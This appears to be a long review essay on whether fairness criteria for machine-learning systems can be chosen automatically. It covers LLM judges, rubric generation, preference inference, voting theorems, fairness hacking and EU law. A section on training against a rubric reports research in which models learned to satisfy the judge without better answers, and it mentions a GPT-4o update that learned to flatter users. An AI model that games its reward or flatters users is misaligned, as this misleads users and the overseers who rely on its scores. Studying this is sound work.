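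On COMPAS, the method reduced the gap in false positive rates between black and white defendants by 25 to 75 per cent without a significant loss of accuracy. On online comment moderation, it reduced gaps related to religion and sexual orientation by up to 40 per cent and raised accuracy by about four points. It also reduced gender gaps in predicting people's occupations from their biographies by more than 20 per cent. The results were less uniform with Mistral, a model whose reasoning was not in the training data. On COMPAS, the method gave Mistral a larger gap in true positive rates than an ordinary majority vote did, but a smaller overall equalised odds gap.

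The idea of fairness behind these scores comes partly from the researchers, who asked GPT-4o-mini to flag steps that rely on stereotypes or other unfair shortcuts, and partly from how GPT-4o-mini applied that description. Its labels matched those of three of the researchers on 75 per cent of a sample of steps, while the researchers matched one another on 88 per cent. Two labellers who each called a random 79 per cent of steps unbiased, GPT-4o-mini's overall rate, would agree on 67 per cent, so its agreement with the researchers was only 8 percentage points higher than this chance level. GPT-4o-mini sometimes flagged a step just for naming a group, and it missed some implicit bias.

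The scorer's ratings also favour one side of the dispute about arrest records. It gave a score of 0.913 to a step that treated 11 prior charges as a sign of risk, although heavier policing may have produced some of those charges. Hall and colleagues note that their data are in English and reflect American society, and that the scorer is likely to miss subtler biases that are visible only in statistics. They themselves chose equalised odds and equal true positive rates as the tests of success, and did not test calibration.

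### Agreement with experts

The clearest negative result comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,147 pairs of answers and had experts write a rubric for each question without seeing the answers. Seven language models then judged the pairs. They picked the better answer 47 to 60 per cent of the time with rubrics they had written themselves, and 73 to 85 per cent of the time with the experts' rubrics.

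One question asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, but gave no interest rate. The experts' rubric required asking for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3 per cent. The gap was widest on safety questions, where methods using model-written rubrics were right only 25 to 39 per cent of the time, often because the rubrics did not require a refusal. Generating more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0 per cent with four rubrics and 46.8 per cent with 32.

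Zhang and colleagues chose hard pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer or looked more polished, so judges should do better on ordinary pairs. Their models also had no reference answers, which probably explains part of the difference from Gunjal and colleagues' results.

Better procedures can narrow the gap. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which uses expert guidance to write rubrics for financial research, matched 60.8 per cent of experts' criteria on one benchmark, compared with 32.5 per cent for the best competing method. But counting matches can mislead. When criteria could match without including the expected value, such as a particular figure, some competing methods covered more of the experts' criteria than FinAutoRubric did, yet one of them produced the ranking of answers that agreed least with the experts' ranking.

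*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes rubrics without any human labels. The system drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. It then adds criteria for faults the rubric missed and removes misleading criteria. The resulting scores agreed 9 per cent better with expert rubrics than those of the best rival generator, and training a small model on the rubrics gave 4.5 per cent better performance on HealthBench.

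This method assumes that the stronger model's answers are better. It deletes a criterion if the stronger model's pass rate is more than 10 percentage points below the weaker model's. Suppose a criterion forbids flattery, and all three of the weaker model's answers pass but only four of the stronger model's five do. The stronger model's pass rate is 20 points lower, so the method would delete the criterion even if flattery were the stronger model's main fault.

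Most such studies compare how two rubrics score the same fixed set of answers. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) instead edits answers to satisfy or violate one rubric, then checks how the other scores them. This is a more demanding test because good answers tend to do well on most criteria, so two rubrics can rank ordinary answers alike while rewarding different qualities. Training may then produce answers that have the qualities one rubric rewards but lack those the other rewards.

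### Rewording a criterion and reversing it

A criterion should produce the same verdict when it is rephrased. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge can agree well with people on average and still change its verdict on individual items when its instructions are reworded. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), scores stayed fairly stable under paraphrasing and reordering if the system first converted the rubric into a fixed specification. Scores from methods that worked directly from the original wording tended to shift more.

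A judge that ignored the criterion would be perfectly stable, so stability is reassuring only if the judge is using the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests this by reversing the meaning of HealthBench criteria while leaving the conversation and the answer unchanged. The verdict should always flip, but it did so in only 16.8 per cent of pairs with Gemma and 32.2 per cent with LLaMA, two families of open models. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, because a small model wrote them and the researchers checked them by hand only informally, but this is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

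### Training against a rubric

A model in training may learn to satisfy the judge without giving better answers, much as an updated version of GPT-4o learned to flatter its users. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models check the judge's verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini judging the medical questions, the three checkers at first unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the criteria it had newly marked as met, and 65 per cent by the end of training. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

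A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. After medical training with this judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong, and about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. Less than 9 per cent depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out.

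No people judged these answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up only once. Still, the same models reversed their preference when the rubric was removed, which a weak judge would not easily explain.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. This may make a rubric harder to exploit, but it cannot penalise errors that no criterion covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair such defects in the rubric before training.

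### What moves into the judge's training

Language models can now write criteria automatically and, in some systems, weight them. DeepSeek's judge can produce a new set of principles for each of a million questions, which no committee could do. These methods come close to automatic choice in the strictest sense, but each still depends on an external standard for what makes a criterion good. DeepSeek uses preference labels, Gunjal and colleagues use reference answers, and Rubricon uses a stronger model's answers.

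How a judge interprets a criterion depends on how it was trained. Mahmoud and colleagues gave several judges the same medical answers and rubrics. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of the three checkers on 92.6 per cent of the criteria, while a small Qwen model agreed on 61.9 per cent. Replacing the judge therefore changes the criterion function even when the rubric stays the same.

A county could adopt and publish a rule that reasoning about defendants must not rely on stereotypes, and never change its wording. If the company that makes the judging model later retrained the model to treat prior charges as a proxy for race, defendants would in effect face a different rule. The county would notice only if it kept a set of human-labelled cases and retested the model on them after every update.

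## Whether any procedure can choose a criterion without a value judgement

Language models that write rubrics still need an outside standard for what makes a rubric good. A simple argument suggests that every method for choosing criteria has the same need. It has two premises:

1. A procedure that chooses between criteria must rank them by some further standard.
2. The data do not fix that standard.

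Someone has chosen the standard that a procedure uses to select a criterion, and that choice is a value judgement. If another program chose the standard, the same argument applies to that program, and so on, in what philosophers call a regress, until it reaches a person.

### When no ranking is needed

The first premise fails if one model is best on every criterion. A tool with an error of 9 per cent and a gap of 2 points would be such a model, if the county could buy one. But it may not be best on criteria that aren't on the list. By Matsui Smola and Smola's theorem, no finite list of tests detects every difference between groups, so whoever chooses the list decides that the missing criteria do not matter.

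A program could also avoid ranking the criteria by drawing one at random, but the odds would then depend on how someone wrote the list. If the list has three variants of demographic parity and one of equalised odds, the program has a three in four chance of drawing some form of demographic parity.

Other methods postpone the choice. Omniprediction postpones the choice of loss, and *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning* (Champion, 2025) describes "a posteriori" methods, in which people state their preferences only after the search for the Pareto front, as in ManyFairHPO. But the county must detain or release each defendant, so it can postpone the choice only until the first case.

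If fairness criteria are treated as evidence, as Fleisher views them, an auditor doesn't need to pick one as the definition of fairness and can weigh several conflicting criteria case by case. But a training procedure needs a fixed rule for combining the criteria, which someone has to supply.

The first premise therefore holds whenever the criteria disagree and a decision is due.

### Reading the standard off people's behaviour

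The second premise looks doubtful if "the data" include records of what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such records to infer a reward function, a formula for what the person wants, that would explain their behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this field and its older counterpart in economics. One study used this method to infer travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and both fields assume that people act rationally on their beliefs.

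*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) examines what happens without that assumption. It explains behaviour $\pi$ by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which represents how a person turns wants into actions, including all their skill, habits and errors. A pair $(p, R)$ fits if $p(R) = \pi$, and an observer sees only $\pi$.

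Suppose a judge always picks tool A over tool C. At least three pairs fit:

| Judge | Reward for A | Reward for C | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 1 | 0 | Picks the tool with the higher reward |
| Contrary | −1 | 0 | Picks the tool with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Picks A whatever the rewards are |

Watching the judge make this choice a thousand more times would not help distinguish the three pairs, because they all predict the same choices. The general proof is that, for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour.

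*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, explains that in physics, two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. Reward functions are not interchangeable if a program will act on them. A county that wanted to satisfy the judge should buy A if the judge is sincere and C if the judge is contrary. If rewards can range from −1 to 1, the wrong purchase can lose up to 2 units of reward. A program with no further knowledge can do no better than toss a coin, which limits the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this, in which every policy risks at least half of the largest possible loss.

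Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a pair. Take any pair $(p,R)$ that fits, including the true one. A few more lines of code can apply $p$ to $R$ to get the behaviour, then build an indifferent planner that always produces that behaviour. So

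$$K(\text{indifferent pair}) \le K(p,R) + c,$$

where $c$ is small in any reasonable programming language. The same holds for the sincere and contrary pairs, which means that the true explanation cannot be much simpler than any of the three.

The planner $-p$ treats every reward as its negative, so the pair $(-p,-R)$ also produces the same behaviour as $(p,R)$ and needs only slightly more code. Simplicity is therefore not enough to distinguish what a judge wants from the exact opposite.

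A believable explanation is probably longer than all of these. Perhaps the judge cares about both error and the gap, but gives too much weight to whichever figure the form lists first. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is, and for which judges. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any explanation people would accept contains many such details. They also acknowledge that simplicity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but only if they already knew the right explanation.

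### How much one must assume about human error

People judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions", which they cannot have learned from observation alone, and hope that a machine will need only a few of these assumptions.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using simulated agents that moved through small grids. Some agents were short-sighted or tempted by nearby rewards, while others misjudged risks. The researchers assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that its rewards are known in some tasks. A neural network then learned the agent's planner, and the researchers measured how much of the maximum reward a program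 could earn by pursuing the inferred goals.

| Assumption about the agent | Reward earned (%) |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0 |
| Errs at random, but less often when errors are costly | 79.7 |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5 |
| Learned planner, starting from near-optimal | 86.4 |
| Learned planner, no such starting point | 2.6 |

Modest assumptions can therefore be enough in principle, and the last row shows how much the result depends on them. Learning the planner also reduced performance when the agent really was optimal. In that case, an exact model of an optimal planner earned 98.1 per cent, compared with 86.9 per cent for the network that had seen some rewards.

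Later results differ on how accurate the assumptions must be. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) construct cases where a tiny error in the model of a person makes the inferred reward badly wrong. But they also prove that if people's choices respond to rewards in a suitably regular way, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Their experiments, including one with human players of a moon-landing game, support the more optimistic result. However, Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data, so they do not address the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

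Skalse and Abate (2024) do not make that assumption in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and their results are less encouraging. If the model is even slightly wrong about how steeply a person discounts the future, the inferred reward function can be about half the maximum distance from the true one. Most models assume exponential discounting, but people seem to discount the near future more steeply. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that behaviour alone does not identify the best policy for people who do.

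A judge may also still be learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an observer assumes only that a learner's average regret shrinks to zero, they can discover the learner's best option but not how the others compare. The county might learn that its judges prefer A and still not know whether to buy B or C if the supplier withdrew A. Stronger guarantees require a stronger assumption about how the learner's mistakes depend on the rewards.

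The county wants to know how bad judges consider a wrongful detention compared with a wrongful release, which is an easier problem than most of these. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how to infer such a ratio from yes-or-no decisions, and assumes that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one. Few people would object to this assumption, which rules out the contrary judge. Under it, a judge who detains everyone with a risk above 75 per cent treats a wrongful detention as three times as bad as a wrongful release.

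But suppose the judge overestimates black defendants' risk by ten points, and so detains them once their true risk reaches 65 per cent. A program that assumes the judge's estimates are accurate would infer that the judge considers wrongful detention only 1.9 times as bad as wrongful release when the defendant is black, and would build the judge's mistake into the criterion as if it were a value. Assuming near-optimal behaviour is harmless for agents in a grid, but here it means treating the racial gap as a preference rather than an error. The second premise therefore still holds, at least for disputed fairness criteria.

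### Letting the criteria vote

A program might avoid weighing the criteria by giving each of them one vote. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show what can go wrong, using published results for three older language models on a test of formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
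| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The majority preference therefore forms a cycle, and a program that kept switching to the majority's choice would never stop. If the program instead compared two models and then compared the winner with the third, the third would always win, so whoever set the order would pick the winner. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the test's 57 subjects.

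The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. With at least three options and two voters, no rule for turning rankings into a single ranking meets all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works whatever rankings the voters submit.
- Social ordering: the result is a complete ranking without cycles.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter ranks one option above another, so does the result.
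- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single voter always gets their way.

Here the voters are criteria and the options are models. Majority voting violates social ordering, and ranking models by average position violates independence. For example, on questions about world history, adding Llama 2 to the comparison moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it, although neither model's results changed. An AutoML system that optimises one metric makes that metric a dictator. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar theorem for learning algorithms and suggests that neither more data nor larger models alone would remove the difficulty.

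Gordienko and colleagues give up universal domain instead, since real criteria do not produce every possible combination of rankings. Majority voting works, for example, if there is an odd number of criteria and the models can be placed in a line so that each criterion ranks one model highest and the others lower the farther they are from it in either direction. Across many sets of models and metrics, voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65 per cent of cases, compared with 66.64 per cent for random rankings. Voting works best when the criteria mostly agree, which is when a developer least needs it. It always gave a consistent ranking with three measures of accuracy, but did so in 80.84 per cent of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

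When there is no overall winner, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest group of models in which each model beats every model outside the group, and then choosing by the application's priorities. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) likewise proposes leaving some options unranked. Both approaches show the conflict openly, but the developer still has to choose.

Giving each criterion one vote also involves a value judgement. Four of the six metrics in the language-model study measure accuracy in slightly different ways, so when those four agree, accuracy decides the result. The people who assembled the list set the weights by choosing which metrics to include, perhaps without noticing.

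### What comparable scores add

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, which show that GPT-4 is more accurate than Qwen1.5 but not by how much. If the scores on different criteria share a scale, a program can average them. *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (2021) credits Ralph Keeney with proving in 1976 that averaging ratings has all the properties Arrow wanted. Averaging removes the cycle, and as long as the scale stays fixed, adding another model cannot change the order of the existing ones.

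The program then needs exchange rates between the criteria. Suppose it starts with each model's accuracy in percentage points and subtracts a penalty for every second and every byte:

| Penalty per second | Penalty per byte | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | **28.8** | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| 200 | 10 | −44.7 | **−35.0** | −52.0 |
| 200 | 100 | −150.0 | −215.0 | **−142.0** |

Any of the three can win depending on the penalties, and the test results give no reason to prefer one set of penalties over another. A company that knows what a second of waiting and a wrong answer cost it might base the penalties on those costs. That would be a good reason for choosing them, but it assumes that the company's costs are what matters.

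Some criteria measure harms in a common unit. For example, wrongful detentions in two groups can both be counted in people, and adding them up requires only the assumption that each person counts equally. That assumption is still a value judgement, but hardly anyone would dispute it. People would find it much harder to agree on how to compare wrongful detentions with wrongful releases.

### A judgement made once and in the open

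A standard can enter a program without anybody choosing it, so the conclusion that someone has chosen the standard is not quite right. A developer may leave a software setting at its default, or average two gaps where a colleague would have added them. Champion distinguishes between values motivating a choice, causing it, resulting from it, and justifying it. The regress argument is weak as a claim about who made a choice but strong as a claim about justification. If a defendant asks why the county uses one standard and not another, the answer "it was the default" explains the choice but doesn't justify it.

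Champion's article in *Philosophy of Science* applies this to a technical decision that looks free of values. Some search methods use priorities among the objectives to head for one trade-off, while others map the Pareto front without priorities. Champion argues that both reliably find Pareto-optimal models, so developers cannot choose between them on that basis alone. In tests on income data, the method without priorities found dominating models in some regions of the front when the fairness objective concerned gender, and the method with priorities did so when the objective concerned race. Developers must therefore appeal to other values. Using priorities is efficient if they want a single model, while mapping the front gives finer control over the trade-off and adapts more easily to new data.

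The evidence for a tie comes mostly from convex problems. On non-convex problems in the same tests, the method with priorities could not produce fronts good enough to compare, so the other method might in fact be better for neural networks. Champion acknowledges this possibility in a footnote.

Champion takes no side on the regress itself, naming three considerations that could justify the choice of method but expressly not asking which further values would decide between them. The article also suggests that the preference for Pareto-optimal models needs an ethical defence, perhaps that developers have a duty to the people they judge to use a model with no avoidable inaccuracy. It therefore supports the view that even the choice of search algorithm involves value judgements, but it does not argue that automation is pointless.

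Automation can reduce the number of value judgements even if, as the regress argument holds, it cannot eliminate them. If a county uses 12 risk tools, retrains each one every year for ten years, and has developers set every threshold by hand, the developers make 120 judgements. Thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 look similar, but they imply that a wrongful detention is 1.5, 2.3 and 4 times as bad as a wrongful release. If the tools used different thresholds, defendants would face different standards, and probably nobody would notice. If the county instead published one ratio and had a program derive the thresholds from it, it would make one judgement, which anyone could read and dispute.

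A single judgement also has risks that scattered ones do not. If the ratio is wrong, it is wrong for every defendant. A general rule can also have consequences that the people who wrote it would reject. Fair-AutoML's rule, for example, starts by giving fairness more weight where reoffending is more common. The county could guard against this by working out what its rule implies for several dozen past cases before adopting it. It would still have to judge whether the results were acceptable, and it could change the rule if they were not.

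## Whether people should make the choice

The regress argument shows that some value judgement is unavoidable, but it doesn't settle who should make it, how often, or in how much detail. A county could have a committee pick a metric and a threshold for every risk tool, or it could state one aim and leave the rest to a program. People who favour the program point to human inconsistency, developers' interests and the number of metrics. Their opponents reply that formulas leave out much of what fairness means, and that somebody has to be accountable for the result.

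### Whose idea of fairness, and in answer to what question

In 2019 Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause tried to find the mathematical definition of fairness that best matches ordinary people's idea of it. They asked online participants which of two models was more discriminatory, and chose each new pair to narrow down which definition best explained that person's answers. Demographic parity fitted best in both of their scenarios, even after the researchers explained the alternatives. If that result held everywhere, developers could adopt demographic parity without asking people which definition they prefer.

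It does not seem to hold everywhere. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 85 people about a system that detects cancer in two groups, Race A and Race B. Across 28 questions, they varied what participants knew about the accuracy of a separate model for each group and the amount of training data. In one question, the separate models were 88 per cent accurate for Race A and 78 per cent for Race B, and Race A had three times as much data. Participants rated the fairness of three joint systems: one with 88 per cent accuracy for both groups, one with 83 per cent for both, and one with 88 per cent for Race A and 78 per cent for Race B.

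Participants favoured equal accuracy when they had no figures for the separate models or when the figures were equal. When the figures differed, they tended to judge a system fairer if it kept the difference. Taken literally, this preference is strange, because the system with 88 per cent for both groups is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Perhaps participants did not believe that such a system was possible. The effect of the amount of data is also unclear. The paper's abstract links acceptance of unequal accuracy to imbalances in the data, but its introduction reports that people found gaps less acceptable when they blamed the data. Recruiting was mostly through university mailing lists and groups for data scientists, so the sample is a poor guide to what patients think.

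Answers also depend on who is asked. *EARN Fairness*, a study of how lay people choose metrics, cites research on loans in which data scientists preferred group fairness and lending experts mainly considered individual fairness. In research on child protection, some participants preferred equalised odds and others demographic parity. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) also lists education and gender as influences on perceived fairness, along with whether people can contest a decision and whether a human oversees it.

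This variation is a good reason not to derive a criterion from a single survey, but a weaker reason to take people out of the decision. Someone who accepts unequal accuracy after learning that one group's cancers are harder to detect has responded to a relevant fact, which a program would also need. Variation is worrying when it comes from irrelevant wording, and automation doesn't remove the effect of wording if the program's objective came from one badly worded question.

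### Picking the result that flatters

Developers also have an interest in which criterion is chosen. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe how a company can try many fairness metrics and report only the favourable ones. They trained a model on American survey data to predict how much medical care people use. Of 12 metrics, eight indicated bias against black people and four indicated bias against white people, so an engineer could cite real results for either conclusion. In artificial data with an accuracy gap of 70 points between two groups, three of the 12 metrics, including demographic parity, detected no bias.

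A company can also choose which groups to test. Analysts who test many groups usually require stronger evidence of a gap, since some groups will show one by chance. But this correction can hide a real gap. In the medical data, the true positive rates of the two racial groups differed by 12.1 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After a correction for testing all 134 recorded attributes, the interval included zero. Correcting for just one attribute besides race would have been enough to make the racial gap statistically insignificant. A company that wants to appear fair could therefore test extra attributes. Meding and Hagendorff recommend fixing the attributes and justifying the metric before anyone sees the results.

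Even with one metric and one pair of groups, a developer can try many models and present one that looks fair. In *D-Hacking*, short for discrimination hacking, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, each designed to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. They repeated this with ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression had an average gap of 20.1 points, about twice that of any other type. On the division where it did best, its gap was 6.7 points, while the other three types had gaps between 8.4 and 12.8. Anyone shown only that division would have judged logistic regression the fairest of the four, although its average gap was the largest.

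Replacing developers' discretion with a fixed procedure doesn't necessarily prevent this mistake, because an automatic search can make it without any dishonest intent. Suppose a program trains 100 models that all have a true gap of 10 points, and the test sample is small enough to give each measured gap an independent standard error of 3 points. The lowest measured gap will be about 2.5 points on average, so the selected model will look much fairer than it is. The developer can also rerun the program with other settings until the result looks good. Committing to a method in advance and checking the selected model on new data protect against flattering choices, and a committee can do both as well as a program can.

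### Hundreds of metrics and a changing world

Large recommendation services may track hundreds of metrics, and no committee could weigh every combination each week. In *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, Bian and You (2025) list 20 measures for fairness alone and classify 14 of them as designed for a single sensitive attribute. A developer who wants to cover two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands has 40 combined groups to compare, and applying ten measures to each group would produce 400 figures.

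People can decide which kinds of harm matter and how serious each one is, and let software monitor the individual figures. The number of metrics is therefore a good reason to automate calculation and search, but a weak reason to automate the choice of principle, which may involve only a few decisions.

A choice made at design time can also become outdated. In another experiment, Black and colleagues trained models in one part of Boston and tested them in another. A random forest had the smallest gap in the first area, at 1.0 point, but its gap grew to 5.9 points in the second. Logistic regression's gap grew from 8.7 to 30.6 points. A program that measured the gap continuously would detect such a change long before an annual review did.

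In that experiment the criterion was still demographic parity, and only the models' performance had changed. Retraining could restore that performance, but it could not correct a ratio of harms that was out of date because the county had replaced detention with community service. Software can detect a drop in performance, but recognizing that the ratio is out of date takes a person who knows what the tool is for.

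### What a formula leaves out

Metrics are simplifications, so a procedure can optimise one while doing harm that the metric doesn't measure. Weerts and colleagues point out that a developer can equalise false positive rates by making the better-off group worse off. In Broward County, raising the rate for white defendants to 44.8 per cent, the rate for black defendants, would wrongly label about 318 more white people as risky without helping any black defendants. An employer could satisfy demographic parity by inviting the least qualified women to interviews and then hiring none of them.

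These are faults of particular formulas. If each group's error rate were also a criterion, the procedure would reject the levelled-down tool as dominated. But somebody must foresee the problem before adding the criterion, and the best remedy may not involve a model at all. Weerts and colleagues suggest that sending people to community service instead of jail could reduce the harm of false positives more than a technical correction would. A program that compares models for detecting benefit fraud also can't recommend that a municipality use machine learning to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied, an alternative that Weerts and colleagues mention.

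"Can Fairness Be Automated?" concludes that fairness cannot be automated, and that fair outcomes require a repeated process guided by people who know the field. The paper still describes a large role for software, which can build and compare models quickly, prevent common evaluation mistakes, and warn users when a group is too small for a reliable estimate. The time this saves may let people reconsider their criteria more often.

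Their case against full automation is convincing if "fairness" means fair results in the world, since much of what produces those results happens outside model training. It is less conclusive about whether a program could choose a better training criterion than a typical developer does. They offer no experiment in which expert-guided teams achieved fairer outcomes than a fixed procedure, and they acknowledge that choosing a metric is difficult in ordinary machine learning too. Existing benchmarks would not settle the question, because the studies of fairness-aware AutoML they reviewed typically used only one to four datasets, which provide little evidence about real-world outcomes.

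### How European courts judge discrimination

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) makes the legal version of the argument. It reviews cases from the European Court of Justice and national courts on indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A claimant must show that harm has occurred or is likely, that it significantly affects a protected group, and that the group fares worse than others in a similar situation. The accused organisation can then dispute the causal link or argue that the rule is a necessary and proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim.

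Each step involves judgements that the law deliberately leaves open. Judges have had to decide whether part-time workers are comparable to full-time ones, and whether clinical therapists and pharmacists do equal work. The relevant population also varies. The Court rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule applied to all of Germany. In one case it needed no statistics, because a preference for applicants with military service plainly disadvantaged women when only men had to serve.

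There is also no fixed threshold for how large a disparity must be. Courts use phrases such as "considerably more" women than men. They have presumed discrimination where women made up 80, 87, 87.9 and 89 per cent of the people affected, and one of the Court's advisers thought 60 per cent would probably be too low. A smaller disparity may be enough if it has persisted for a long time.

In *Seymour-Smith*, a British case about protection from unfair dismissal, the Court said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men and women who could and could not meet a requirement. In the workforce, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women could meet it, and the Court did not consider this difference large enough. The same figures mean that women were 38 per cent more likely than men to be unable to meet it, which sounds more serious.

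Whether a tool looks discriminatory can depend on the method of comparison. Of the defendants whom COMPAS labelled higher risk in ProPublica's two largest groups, 72 per cent were black, which is below every percentage in the successful cases about women. But under the method used in *Seymour-Smith*, the comparison is between the 41.2 per cent of black defendants and the 65.2 per cent of white defendants who got the favourable label, a gap almost three times as large as the one in that case. A program that learned a threshold from the cases about women could therefore clear a tool that would look suspect under the *Seymour-Smith* method.

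Wachter and colleagues conclude that fairness "cannot and arguably should not be automated", because a program cannot consider the local social and political facts on which judges rely. They still want courts to receive a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of those rejected with its share of those accepted, within each category that may legitimately affect the decision, and then averages the results. In a well-known study of university admissions, women seemed to be at a disadvantage overall, but within departments they made up on average 42 per cent of those admitted and 40 per cent of those rejected. The judge still has to reach a verdict, and someone has to decide whether department is a legitimate category.

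The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that judges who have flexibility will use it sensitively. Wachter and colleagues report that courts have often ignored the comparison the Court recommends, and that even in *Seymour-Smith* the Court explicitly discussed only the people who met the requirement. Some of the variation between cases is probably inconsistency. They also concede that loose standards help people who want to discriminate, because they can design systems around whichever metric suits them. And a developer has to choose a criterion long before a judge sees the case. The review therefore gives good reason not to let a program decide whether discrimination was unlawful, but it does not rule out using one to choose among models beforehand.

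*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law: Why the Law is not a Decision Tree* (2023) finds that both computer scientists and courts often leave their assumptions about equality unstated. As the subtitle suggests, legal questions may not fit tools like the Fairness Compass. Its first question is whether a law or policy requires equal representation, and a lawyer may be unable to answer that with yes or no.

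### Someone to answer for the choice

Under the European rules, an organisation that cannot refute a disparity must justify it, and saying that a program selected the criterion would not justify it. Defendants have a similar interest in a justification, even if few of them could discover the disparity on their own.

Having people make the choice does not guarantee that anyone can explain it or be held accountable for it either. When a supplier chooses the training metric, a county sets the threshold, and a judge makes the final decision, each can blame the other two. Committees also reach compromises that no member can fully explain. If the county's council instead published a rule for a program to apply, the council could be held accountable for that rule, even though it never saw the thresholds the program set.

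Dividing responsibility works only if the division is explicit. Someone has to be responsible for the list of criteria, someone for the limits, and someone for checking that the tool stays within them. Otherwise, people can also blame the tool, which can't be questioned.

### Current legal requirements

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending, policing and justice. Providers must examine their data for biases that are likely to lead to prohibited discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. The systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. People must be able to oversee the systems, override their outputs and stop them, and must remain aware that people tend to trust machines too much.

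Under the 2024 text, most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. One reason was that the European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline for technical standards that turn phrases like "appropriate level" into something a company can test.

The Act does not specify a fairness metric or an acceptable gap, so it leaves considerable room for automatic selection. But providers must test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand, so they cannot choose the metric after seeing the scores. A system may also need a new assessment if it changes after approval in ways the provider did not plan and document. Planning and documenting the changes could be easier for a procedure that adjusts a threshold within stated bounds than for one that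 replaces its criterion in response to complaints. The oversight duty applies to the system in use and does not require a person to have chosen the training criterion.

New York City took the opposite approach for hiring tools. Since July 2023 it has enforced a law that requires employers to have an independent bias audit, no more than a year old, before using certain automated tools. The rules specify the metric, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate. The ratio is calculated by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

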